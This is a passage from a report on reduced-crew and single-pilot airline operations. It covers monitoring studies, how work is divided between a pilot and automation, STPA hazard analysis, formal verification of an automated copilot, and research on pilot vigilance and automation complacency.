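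The full study, *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), counted 899 deviations, about 15 per flight. Of these, 194 concerned checklists, 391 monitoring and 314 other procedures. Crews caught fewer than one in five, which undermines any safety argument that treats the cross-check as a reliable barrier. The figure doesn't mean that second pilots miss four out of five dangerous errors, because most deviations were minor, such as a late callout, and a crew may let a harmless one pass.

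Accident records show the same weakness. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) reports 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist that should have caught the omission did not. Similarly, in Madrid in August 2008, an MD-82 attempted to take off without its flaps set, and the warning that should have alerted the crew did not sound.

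Two pilots can also fail together. On a Helios Airways Boeing 737 in August 2005, neither pilot recognised that the cabin was not pressurised, and both lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The autopilot flew the planned route until the fuel ran out. The second pilot was a poor safeguard here because the thin air affected both pilots. An automatic emergency descent like the A350's would have been better.

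These findings partly help an applicant for reduced-crew operations, because a machine might catch more forgotten flaps and missed callouts than a human colleague does. But they cover only errors that observers or investigators could count, so they leave out suggestions that stop a captain from making a bad decision, since those leave no deviation to record.

There is less evidence about the accidents that pilots prevent. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper on electric air taxis by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, cites a review of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. Pilots therefore had to improvise a response to faulty equipment in roughly a quarter of the incidents. The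 review covers only successes, so it doesn't show how often pilots succeed. It also doesn't separate the second pilot's contribution from what one good pilot would have done alone. Before designers change people's roles, Neogi and colleagues want researchers to study how people keep everyday operations safe.

### Who could take over the work

The simplest option is to give a task to the remaining pilot, who already knows the situation, needs no new equipment and can check some things alone, such as whether the altitude set on the autopilot matches the clearance. But Rutten and colleagues warn that in a self-check the same person can cause both the error and the failure to find it. A pilot who has misunderstood the clearance will check the setting against that same misunderstanding.

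Automation can monitor while the pilot flies, comparing many readings continuously without getting tired. After ice blocks an airspeed sensor, for instance, it could use trends in other data to work out which readings are reliable. ARIAS proposes a separate monitor that compares the whole flight with a model of safe flying. Such a monitor is best at catching departures from clear rules. It could reject an airport whose runway is too short, but would have difficulty determining which of two suitable airports is better for a sick passenger.

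Automation could instead do the flying. This would free the pilot to deal with a fault, a fire or a difficult decision, which is valuable when there is no colleague to share the work. But the pilot would have to monitor the automation, which would need to keep flying when sensors fail instead of disconnecting as today's autopilots do.

The physical connection to the controls can also cause problems. Alves and colleagues studied a video of a robot arm that Aurora Flight Sciences had built to operate an existing cockpit. While the arm performed a correct action, part of it leaned on the control yoke for four seconds, which could disconnect the autopilot on many aircraft.

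A ground operator would restore a human second opinion. NASA researchers have considered an enhanced or "super" dispatcher, a pilot on the ground who watches several flights and becomes the dedicated first officer for one of them when it runs into trouble. The dispatcher would have access to weather data and company engineers, and would not share the onboard pilot's fatigue. But this depends on a secure and reliable data link, and an operator who joins during an emergency has to understand the situation quickly. Rutten and colleagues add that operators may get bored between emergencies and then suddenly have too much to do. They also expect an incoming operator to watch the traffic for five to ten minutes and receive a briefing before taking over a shift.

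A ground operator could also accompany one flight from start to finish. Rutten and colleagues think this unrealistic, because it still uses two pilots and makes it harder for them to communicate.

Cabin crew could take over some of the monitoring of the pilot's health. European guidance on controlled rest already recommends frequent contact between the cabin and the pilot who stays awake, and one manufacturer has suggested regular cabin checks during eMCO. These visits might also relieve boredom. Flight attendants can tell whether a pilot is awake, but without pilot training they cannot check a flight path. Under some SiPO proposals, a specially trained flight attendant, an air marshal or a commuting pilot would also help land the aircraft. That person would have to be on every flight and keep in practice, which would use up some of the savings. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew at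 all.

### Choosing an owner

For tasks that consist of detecting a failure, Alves and colleagues describe a method by Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman for comparing a person with a machine. In simplified form, with correct responses costing nothing, it is:

expected cost = P × M × A + (1 − P) × F × B

P is the probability of a failure, M is the chance of missing it, and A is the loss if it is missed. F is the chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong, and B is the loss from a false alarm.

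Suppose a failure occurs on one flight in 1,000, and missing it counts as a loss of 1,000 units. The pilot misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal flights. The machine misses 1% of failures but raises a false alarm on 2% of normal flights. With these invented figures, whether the pilot or the machine is the better choice depends on the loss assigned to a false alarm.

| Cost of a false alarm | Expected cost per flight, pilot | Expected cost per flight, machine |
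|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10 units | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The machine is the better choice if a false alarm is only a brief distraction, but the pilot is better if a false alarm leads to an unnecessary diversion.

Neogi and colleagues object to dividing work only by whether the pilot or the machine is better at each task. If the machine gets everything it does well, the pilot may no longer know enough to do the rest. For example, a machine that handles all radio calls might make fewer mistakes than a pilot but leave the pilot unaware of a change in the clearance. They recommend considering how tasks depend on each other, so that the pilot can still deal with the unexpected. This is sound advice, but it is much harder to turn into a calculation than a task-by-task comparison.

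They also point out that reassigning a task can create new work for the pilot. If a machine performs the task but the pilot remains responsible for the result, the pilot has to monitor the machine, and that monitoring belongs on the list.

A team led by Amy Pritchett at Penn State University studied the effect with a computer model of a drone delivery service, in which five electric aircraft made 60 flights in a day. One aircraft had a failing battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a flight. The researchers varied which information each agent had and when monitoring took place. No arrangement detected the problem perfectly, and monitoring added to every agent's workload. When workload rose, the simulated agents put off monitoring until it was too late to help. The model contained no real people, so its detection rates are weak evidence of how airline pilots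 would perform. But busy pilots could plausibly put off monitoring too, because a skipped check usually goes unnoticed, while a delayed radio call brings an immediate complaint.

### Who decides when pilot and machine disagree

When two pilots disagree, the captain decides. American flight rules let the captain break other rules as far as an emergency requires. When one crew member is a machine, designers have to decide in advance who has the final say, and Alves and colleagues describe two ways they can get this wrong.

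An authority gap arises when neither the pilot nor the automation acts because each leaves control to the other, as when an autopilot hands back control without the pilot noticing. An authority overlap arises when both act at once. In 1994, the first officer of an Airbus A300 accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb, while approaching Nagoya to land. He pushed the nose down while the automation pulled it up. Pushing on the yoke did not disengage that aircraft's autopilot below 1,500 feet. The aircraft stalled and crashed.

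Alves and colleagues argue that only one party can have the final say in any situation. If the pilot can always override the machine, it cannot prevent a deliberate crash, but if it can lock the pilot out, the pilot cannot correct its faults. They allow no exceptions, and their argument is hard to refute in the case of a deliberate crash.

A compromise is more feasible for illness. A designer could require several deliberate steps to override the machine, which a healthy pilot could complete but a pilot having a seizure could not. This would protect against many medical emergencies while leaving the pilot with final authority. It would not help with a confused pilot who can still follow the steps.

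Final authority settles who wins an argument, but it's better to resolve the disagreement before it comes to that. ARIAS lists four exchanges that a pilot and a machine need to be able to have:

- The machine queries a doubtful command. If the pilot asks for speed brakes when the aircraft is too fast for them, it reports the speed and asks for confirmation.
- The machine gives its reasons for anything it does without an order. If it begins to descend, the pilot should not have to guess why.
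- The machine shows its current role for as long as it has that role, so that the pilot can see at any time who is flying.
- Pilot and machine reconcile different versions of procedures. Either may be out of date, because the airline may have updated the machine without briefing the pilot, or the pilot may have read a change that nobody has loaded yet.

There is no simple rule for what the machine should do when it and the pilot have different versions of a procedure. If it always defers to the pilot, it may follow a procedure that the airline withdrew for safety reasons, and if it never defers, it may reject a correct command. Alves and colleagues leave open whether the machine should revert to the older version, but say it may need to tell the pilot about changes that affect safety. A practical safeguard would be to compare version dates before departure, when there is time to resolve any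 difference.

### Persuading a pilot who is wrong

A pilot in an emergency may already be acting on a different explanation from the automated system's, but research on explainable AI usually assumes a neutral listener who only needs to learn how the system reached its recommendation. In 1978, the captain of Air India Flight 855 trusted a faulty attitude indicator shortly after take-off from Bombay. Another crew member tried to point out the problem, but the captain kept turning the wrong way and the Boeing 747 crashed into the sea.

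A less serious case shows that a pilot may not respond to a correct warning. The crew of a Boeing 737 was practising a satellite-guided approach to Jacksonville when the captain, who was flying, unintentionally changed the autopilot mode. The first officer pointed this out and then told him several times to stop descending, but the captain was too absorbed in the unfamiliar procedure to respond. The aircraft descended to about 1,700 feet where the chart required 2,600, and the crew corrected the altitude only after air traffic control intervened.

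Alves and colleagues draw on Christopher Bearman's study of incident reports, which distinguished disagreements about what the aircraft should do, differences in the information each person had, and different judgements of the same information. Differences in judgement were the hardest to resolve. Most explanations from a machine would supply information, so they would work best when the pilot lacks a fact. They would help less when the pilot has already seen the reading and dismissed it as a sensor fault.

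To change such a pilot's mind, a machine would have to work out what the pilot believes, find evidence against it and present that evidence in the seconds available. Alves and colleagues therefore want the machine to report its assessment of the flight throughout, so that a disagreement with the pilot shows up before it becomes urgent. They expect evidence that such a dialogue will work to come only from simulation, experiment and experience, and they don't claim that anyone can prove it in advance.

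Persuasive advice could lead a pilot to abandon a correct decision when the machine is wrong, for example because it has a bad sensor. A useful test would therefore include cases where the pilot is right and cases where the machine is right, and measure how often the crew reaches the right answer instead of how often the pilot accepts the advice.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems by how they share work with people. Its levels apply only to AI, whereas Sheridan's scale can describe any automation:

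- Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by organising information or suggesting options.
- Level 2 systems work together with a person, who oversees them and can step in.
- Level 3 is advanced automation, which can decide and act with little or no human involvement.

EASA's November 2025 proposed rule covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Levels 1 and 2). It sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments when Ryan reported on the rule that September. The June 2026 concept paper also covers Level 3. EASA expects the newer applications to allow operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

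FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, fits Level 1. It helps a crew gather facts, compare options and identify uncertainty, but the pilot makes the decision. An AI version of Garmin's Autoland would belong at Level 3, because nobody in the cockpit could supervise it when the pilot is unresponsive. SiPO needs a function like this as its most important safeguard, and if the function were built with AI, it would fall outside the rule EASA has proposed so far.

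### Lowering the landing gear under two allocations

Lowering the landing gear on approach is a small task, but it involves a command, a check, an action and a confirmation. Under eMCO both pilots would be in their seats and could do it as they do now. Under SiPO, either the pilot or the machine could be flying.

| Step | Two pilots | Pilot flies, machine monitors | Machine flies, pilot monitors |
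|---|---|---|---|
| Decide that it is time | Pilot flying | Pilot | Machine |
| Check that the speed is safe | Pilot monitoring | Machine | Machine |
| Lower the gear | Pilot monitoring | Machine | Machine |
| Confirm that it is down and locked | Both pilots | Machine reports, pilot checks the lights | Machine reports, pilot checks the lights |
| Notice if everyone has forgotten | Either pilot | Machine | Pilot |

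When the pilot is flying, the sequence stays close to current practice. The pilot calls for the gear, and the machine checks the speed, lowers the gear and reports that it is down. If the aircraft is too fast, the machine leaves the gear up and explains why. If the pilot forgets to call, the machine has to prompt the pilot, so a machine that only responds to commands would not replace the second pilot even in this simple task.

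The pilot also needs a way to act when the machine wrongly refuses a command. For example, a pilot who suspects that a speed sensor has failed might move the gear lever by hand. Alves and colleagues say the machine should then question the action instead of sending an opposing command.

When the machine is flying, it lowers the gear once the conditions for doing so are met and informs the pilot. The pilot has less to do, but the error to watch for is harder to catch. A wrong action makes a noise or lights a lamp, but if a bad sensor keeps the machine from lowering the gear, the pilot gets no cue and has to remember that the gear should have come down by now.

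A separate monitor could help, but only with the right rule. For example, Alves and colleagues suggest that the landing gear should be up above 5,000 feet or 250 knots, except in emergencies. That rule would detect gear lowered too early, but not a failure to lower it at all. The monitor would need another rule for low altitude to detect that, like the one in the ground proximity warnings that airliners already carry.

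The allocation can also change halfway through. If the pilot takes over at 1,500 feet, the machine may stop managing the gear while the pilot assumes the gear is already down. Each allocation works on its own, but the switch between them leaves nobody responsible for the gear. A hazard analysis therefore has to look for hazards created by the switch as well as faults within each allocation. One remedy is for the machine to report the gear's position during the handover and keep prompting the pilot until the gear is down or the pilot abandons the landing.

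## Finding the hazards of the new division of work

If the pilot relies on the automation to lower the landing gear, but the automation is designed to leave that to the pilot, an aircraft can land with its wheels up even though the gear, sensors and software all work. Conventional hazard analysis can miss this because it focuses mainly on parts that fail. In a fault tree, analysts start from an accident and work down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences upwards. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, warns that such methods may overlook unsafe interactions between components when the technology is new.

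Alves and colleagues point out that safety assessments also mostly leave out what happens after an autopilot disconnects and a pilot has to take over. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew stalled the aircraft. In a reduced-crew operation, the only pilot might be fighting a cockpit fire when the automation hands back control.

### Hazards in which nothing breaks

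Even when the pilot and the machine work properly, there can be an authority gap, in which neither acts, or an overlap, in which both do. The two can also have different information about the flight, because it reaches them by different routes. The pilot reads displays, listens to the radio and attends training, while the machine receives data over a network and gets software updates. For example, if controllers change the runway by radio and the pilot forgets to enter the change, the pilot prepares to land on one runway and the machine on another, although no equipment has failed.

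Certified aircraft already have hazards of this kind. Some have software that shuts down an engine if it is stuck at high thrust while the pilots are trying to stop on the runway. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) describes three flaws in such a system that could shut down both engines. One required no failure. If the pilots moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions, the interaction of three systems would shut down both engines.

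In 2018, an engine protection system of this type caused both engines of an aircraft to flame out. The aircraft landed but was stuck on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines. Maintenance staff could not find the problem, since no component had failed.

### The steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a matter of control. Its analysts ask how a person or a computer could give a command that is wrong for the situation, whether or not anything has broken. Nancy Leveson of MIT has been developing the method since 2004, and its main guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). The analysis has four steps:

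1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome to prevent, such as a death or a wrecked aircraft. A hazard, in the definition that Neogi, Young and Dill use in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what feedback they receive.
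3. Identify the unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because the controller does not give it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might seem reasonable to the controller. Often the controller has a wrong picture of the aircraft, perhaps because feedback is missing or late.

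From the results, analysts write safety constraints, which are rules that the design, the procedures or the training must enforce.

For each unsafe control action, the analysts specify the controller, the command, how the command is unsafe and the context. In the engine example, one unsafe control action is the protection software commanding a shutdown while the aircraft is in flight. The same command could prevent an accident on the runway, so the analysts have to ask what could make the software act as if a flying aircraft were on the ground. A participant in the regulators' evaluation of STPA put the general question as "why would the controller believe it's a good idea".

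### The landing gear, worked through

Alves and colleagues used STPA to analyze how a machine that replaces one of the pilots would lower the landing gear. They present this as a demonstration, not a complete analysis. One hazard they identify is that the gear is not down before touchdown. The aircraft may crash or catch fire if the pilots don't know this, but if they notice in time, they can abandon the landing and try again, which causes a delay.

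The control structure has one level for the flight itself, including the pilot, the machine, the sensors and the landing gear, and another for the organisations around it, such as the aircraft's operator and those who train the crew. The diagram has separate lines for the pilot's and the machine's commands to lower the gear. The pilot operates a control by hand, while the machine sends a message over a network, so the two commands can go wrong in different ways.

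The table applies the four types of unsafe action to both controllers. Alves and colleagues trace the causes of one entry, the machine's failure to lower the gear, and the other entries are illustrations.

| Type | Unsafe action by the pilot | Unsafe action by the machine | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Leaves the gear up, believing that the machine will lower it | Does not lower the gear before touchdown | One of them must always be responsible for the gear, and a separate warning must sound if it is up near the ground |
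| Given when unsafe | Lowers the gear above its speed limit | Raises the gear after the pilot has lowered it for landing | The machine must question a doubtful command and must not simply reverse it |
| Wrong time | Lowers the gear too late to stabilise the approach | Lowers the gear before the pilot expects the extra drag | The gear must be down by a set height, and the machine must announce the action first |
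| Wrong duration | Stops operating the emergency release before the gear is free | Withdraws the command before the gear has locked | The command must continue until the gear is down and locked |

Alves and colleagues arrange the causes of the machine's failure to lower the gear as a tree. The first cause is that the machine has learned to lower the gear only under certain conditions, such as a particular aircraft mode and particular sensor readings. Below it is a failed sensor, which keeps the machine from recognising that those conditions are met. The next level gives the reasons the sensor failure matters: nobody tested the sensor's reliability properly, or nobody trained the machine to handle its loss.

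A fault tree could also find the failed sensor. But the conditions might remain unmet even with every sensor working, for instance if a late runway change leaves the aircraft in a mode that the designers didn't expect during an approach. A second sensor would not help in that case. A better constraint is that the machine must alert the pilot, by a set height, that the gear is still up and identify the unmet condition.

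### Voice commands in a noisy cockpit

The most recent application to single-pilot flying, *Safety in Single-Pilot Operations* (Carvalho, 2026), concerns the same part of the flight. It analyses a system that would let pilots set the landing gear, flaps and ground spoilers by voice. The system could reduce a lone pilot's physical workload but would not work above a certain noise level.

One unsafe action is therefore to give a voice command when the cockpit is too noisy. Carvalho found three ways in which this could happen, each with its own remedy:

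- The system doesn't tell the pilot that voice control is unavailable, so it must provide that feedback.
- The pilot wrongly thinks that voice control is available, so training must teach pilots to recognise when it is not.
- The pilot knows that it is unavailable but keeps trying, so training must discourage this and a procedure must provide an alternative, such as using the levers or abandoning the landing.

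The third case is easy to miss in an analysis of equipment, because all the information the system gave the pilot was correct. The pilot loses time repeating the command, and the aircraft may not be ready to land. Alarms and wind noise could also make voice control unavailable in an emergency, when a lone pilot would most want it.

Carvalho's work is at an early, conceptual stage. Specialists in human factors and flight-deck operations reviewed it, but no pilots have tested the resulting requirements in a simulator. There is less work on remote crew members. Schmid and Stanton (2019), in *The Training of Operators in Single Pilot Operations*, used the accident model behind STPA to look for hazards in the training of remote operators. They noted that researchers had seldom used the model to predict problems.

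### Proving properties of a human-machine team

Alves and colleagues expect STPA to need extensions when two intelligent controllers share an aircraft. They suggest, among other things, writing down what each controller assumes about the other and checking whether the assumptions are compatible. The Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems (AHMIIAS) project, funded by NASA and led by Collins Aerospace, has done this with formal verification, in which software checks a mathematical model of a design against precisely stated properties.

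*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) applies the approach to an air taxi with one pilot and an automated copilot. In one scenario, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The copilot compares the GPS position with those from two other sensors, warns the pilot and recommends a different sensor. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, so the pilot abandons the landing and the copilot proposes alternatives. The pilot makes the final decision in both scenarios.

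The researchers described the pilot, the copilot and the sensors in AADL, a standard language for modelling the architecture of embedded systems. They gave the pilot and the copilot each a contract stating how they would behave. A tool called AGREE then checked whether the team would have nine desired properties if both kept to their contracts. One property limits how long the aircraft can rely on a bad sensor. In simplified form, with t as the current time step:

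the sensor in use is unreliable at t → the pilot disagrees with the warning at t, or the sensor was still reliable at t − 1, or no reliable sensor was available at t − 1

The proof works because the pilot's contract requires an answer one step after each warning. If the pilot agrees, the copilot switches to the recommended sensor. If the pilot disagrees, the aircraft keeps the old sensor, which the property allows.

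However, another proved property is that the sensor must not change if the pilot rejects the warning, even when the warning is correct. The copilot can also be wrong, because it accepts a sensor as reliable if its position roughly matches that of at least one other sensor. If two sensors had the same error, the copilot would accept both and reject the third, correct one. The proof shows that the team follows its agreed procedure, but not that the aircraft's position data are correct.

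### Checking the copilot itself

The team properties also depend on the copilot keeping to its contract. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote the copilot as a set of rules in Soar, a system for building software agents that reason somewhat like people. They automatically translated the rules into the language of nuXmv, a model checker that searches for any sequence of events that would violate a requirement. They ran 24 checks for the sensor scenario and 26 for the abandoned landing, and also flew both scenarios in a flight simulator program.

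The work uncovered nine errors: five in the copilot's design, one in its requirements, two in the translation and one in the pilot's expected behaviour. For example, the throttle setting could exceed its maximum because a rule left out the case where it equalled the limit. More seriously, the copilot did not check that a sensor was reliable before recommending it, although its contract required this check and the team proof relied on it.

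When one variable had the wrong type, the model checker accepted properties that should have failed. The researchers caught the error because they had included properties they expected to be false, a useful precaution for anyone presenting such proofs as evidence.

The two models also didn't fully match, because the architecture model included the concept of a recommended sensor and the Soar copilot didn't. The researchers therefore had to check the nearest equivalent of some requirements. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a problem statement from a research group at the US Naval Postgraduate School, says that no current method links desired properties of a whole system to requirements that engineers can verify, particularly for human-machine teams. AHMIIAS comes close to making that link for two scenarios.

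### When the pilot does not answer

The 2021 study left the analysis of late and missing responses to future work. Davis's *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* reports that the project later analysed such faults, including a delayed response from the pilot. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives the result for a pilot who doesn't respond at all.

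Two team properties failed. One was that the pilot answers warnings, which was bound to fail. The other was the limit on using an unreliable sensor, for which the analysis tool found a two-step counterexample. In the first step, the aircraft is using sensor 1, which is unreliable, and the copilot recommends sensor 2. In the second, the pilot has not answered, so the aircraft is still using sensor 1. This is the most important case for reduced-crew operations because a pilot who does not answer may be asleep or ill.

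The newer copilot can switch sensors by itself if the pilot doesn't answer within five seconds and the error is in a range that always triggers a warning. This makes the system depend less on the pilot but drops the earlier rule that the sensor changes only with the pilot's agreement. If the pilot needed six seconds to decide that the warning was false, the sensor would already have changed.

The copilot also learns when to warn. For intermediate errors, it becomes more likely to repeat a type of warning that the pilot accepted and less likely to repeat one that the pilot rejected. Davis says the project proved every requirement again after adding a learning function. But the architecture model that Ganeriwala and colleagues describe covers only the exchange of warnings and answers, not how the pilot's answers change later warnings, so it cannot rule out that a pilot who keeps dismissing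 correct warnings will teach the copilot to give fewer of them.

### Modelling what the pilot believes

In AHMIIAS, the pilot is little more than a source of answers. An appendix by Alves and colleagues looks at whether a model could also represent what the pilot knows and believes. In the logic they examine, knowledge must be true, whereas a belief need only be consistent:

- if the pilot knows P, then P is true;
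- if the pilot believes P, the pilot does not also believe that P is false.

Seth Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe, who created this logic, had used it to explain four accidents, including the Air India crash in which the captain trusted a faulty attitude indicator. They blamed a failure of "negative introspection", meaning that the pilots did not know what they did not know. Alves and colleagues reproduced the Air India proof with a computer and found it valid but unconvincing. Nothing in it connected the instruments to the captain's action, so it would still have been valid if "today is Christmas Day" had replaced the statement about the instruments, as long as that was also false. Alves and colleagues preferred the simpler explanation that the captain acted on a false belief.

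They then built a small model of their own, loosely based on Air France 447. It tracks the real state of the aircraft and, separately, what the pilot believes about it. A model checker found a route to a stall in four steps:

1. The airspeed sensors become blocked, which disconnects the autopilot and disables the stall protection.
2. The instruments disagree. The pilot notices that the autopilot is off but still believes that the stall protection works.
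3. The pilot pulls back on the sidestick.
4. The aircraft stalls.

A designer could use this result to require a clear indication that the protection is off. The model checker showed when the mistake would be dangerous, but this isn't evidence that real pilots would make it, because the analysts wrote the rule that a pilot with this false belief may pull back. Alves and colleagues consider both approaches too preliminary to recommend or reject.

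### Evidence that the methods find more

The best evidence for STPA comes from an FAA-sponsored evaluation, which Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) report in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*. Experts from the FAA, EASA, ICAO, NASA and the Brazilian aviation authority learned the method and applied it to systems that had already passed standard safety assessments. A separate team collected real events that involved these systems and were unknown to the experts, who then compared the events with their findings. The flaws they had found in the engine protection system matched the causes of the 2018 event and of a similar one in 2016.

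This is strong evidence that STPA can find dangerous flaws that earlier assessments missed. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from STPA itself, because no comparable group spent the same time re-examining the systems with fault trees. Thomas is also a co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, and Van Houdt was one of the project's FAA sponsors.

Much of the rest of the evaluation consists of opinions. In the survey that vanHoudt and Thomas present, 87% of the participants said that safety assessments should include STPA. Asked whether STPA would catch the problems of the 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, 69% said yes, 6% said no and 25% did not answer. These percentages would fit a group of 16 people, and the participants already knew how the accidents had happened.

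Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) made a more direct comparison in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They had 21 students apply fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis, and STPA to anti-lock brakes, train doors and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students identified more software safety requirements with STPA but needed more time, and they found the three methods about equally easy to use. The result supports using STPA for software, although students are not experienced safety analysts and a longer list of requirements does not necessarily make a system safer.

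The evidence for formal verification is the list of errors that the AHMIIAS researchers found in their own design. Ordinary testing might also have caught some of these errors, but the project did not compare the two methods.

### What depends on the analyst

Two teams could apply STPA to the same cockpit and produce different lists of hazards. STPA provides the questions, but analysts need to know the aircraft and its pilots well enough to imagine the answers. Alves and colleagues therefore doubt that STPA alone would find every hazard of a system that nobody has used yet. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend a team from several disciplines, led by a facilitator who typically has years of experience with large STPA projects.

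Software may do some of the work of finding hazards. *Improving System Safety in Aviation* (2025) describes a language model that extracts losses, hazards and constraints from a document on how an aircraft will operate. A separate tool checks the extracted statements, and the part that detects incorrect sentences was about 89% accurate. This could save time at the start of an analysis, but checking the extracted statements does not identify hazards that were left out.

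Regulators need expertise as well. ICAO (2024) has issued guidance on STPA, but Thomas and Van Houdt found that the FAA had no guidance for applicants submitting an STPA-based analysis and no specific criteria for reviewing one. They also noted that a company that finds new hazards with a stronger method has little reason to tell the regulator, because doing so could delay certification. A regulator that wants such analyses for reduced-crew operations may have to require them.

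### Why neither method gives a probability

STPA produces a list of unsafe actions and their causes, without frequencies. A model checker determines whether a sequence of events is possible in the model, but not how often it would happen. Both methods suit an applicant who has to show equal protection in every scenario. An applicant who wants to offset a higher risk in one scenario against a lower risk in another needs frequencies from another source.

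Accident and incident records are one place to look for hazards. *Single Pilot Concept of Operations* examined 47 accidents and 237 incidents involving small single-pilot jets, and added expert interviews and a survey of 100 airline pilots. Analysts would need the number of hours these jets had flown to turn the counts into rates. The rates would apply only to hazards that an airliner shares with a small jet, so they would not cover most failures of a new automated copilot.

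A formal proof also does not reduce the probability of an accident to zero, because its assumptions may fail. For the AHMIIAS copilot, the missing figure is how often a real pilot would respond correctly to a warning within five seconds. That depends on how alert the pilot remains after hours of watching automation that rarely goes wrong.

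## Judging whether a person can still monitor the automation

In a reduced-crew operation, the remaining person spends most of the time watching automation that is working properly. If it fails without setting off an alarm, that person has to notice. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the Second World War, when radar operators were missing echoes on their screens. They have found that people tend to monitor poorly over long, quiet stretches and do better when they have an active part in the task or a clear alert to respond to.

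### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation can make the operator's job harder. She observed that designers tend to regard people as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which usually include dealing with failures.

A company installs a computer because it decides faster and more accurately than a person, then asks a person to check its decisions. The person can't repeat the calculations in time, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

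Taking over from the automation is even harder than monitoring it. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may control the process like a beginner. Experts also have a mental picture of what the process is doing and will do next, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act without that picture, usually when something has gone wrong and the task demands more skill than normal.

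Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. In February 1985, an engine lost power on a China Airlines Boeing 747 cruising over the Pacific. The autopilot held the wings nearly level until it could no longer compensate, while the crew concentrated on the engine and the falling airspeed. The aircraft then rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the captain recovered it. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously" and should report unusual corrections as well as outright failures.

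### How monitoring breaks down

Researchers distinguish several mechanisms:

- The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection over time. Bainbridge, drawing on Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, put the limit of effective visual attention at about half an hour when very little happens.
- Automation complacency is poorer checking by people who have come to rely on the automation.
- Mind wandering is thinking about something unrelated to the task, sometimes without realising it.
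- Loss of situation awareness happens to people who are "out of the loop". They no longer know what the system is doing because they are not controlling it.
- Skill fade affects both hand flying and the mental work of navigating and diagnosing faults.

The remedy depends on why a pilot monitors poorly. Short shifts would help if the problem were simply time on watch, but they would do little for a pilot who has learned over many years that the automation hardly ever needs checking.

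### Automation that fails at a steady rate

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency impairs performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

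For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people with the variable one. The changes in performance apparently gave people a reason to keep checking the routine.

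When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable. So they could see the failures but gave them less attention when they had other work. This is one of the more encouraging results for a lone pilot, who has little else to do in a quiet cruise. But the automated routine failed often enough for the researchers to measure detection within minutes, whereas a pilot may fly for years without seeing a particular automatic function fail.

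In a 1996 experiment by Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman, the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. Participants with several tasks were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session rather than early. The session was much shorter than a solo cruise segment.

### What airline pilots do while monitoring

In 1972, an Eastern Air Lines crew was preoccupied with a landing-gear light that had not come on, and nobody noticed the aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by giving one pilot the explicit job of monitoring, including required callouts as the aircraft approaches an assigned altitude.

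In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) measured how well 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, made these callouts in a full-motion simulator. The flight segments lasted 16.5 minutes on average. The pilot in the other seat was working with the researchers and did not volunteer any help. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the participants whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

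The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot missed none. Whether they made a callout depended heavily on what else they were doing and thinking about.

| Situation | Callouts made |
|---|---|
| Only monitoring when the callout was due | 93 of 113 (82%) |
| Talking or operating equipment when it was due | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Arrival, thinking about the flight soon afterwards | 53 of 58 (91%) |
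| Arrival, thinking about something else soon afterwards | 15 of 22 (68%) |
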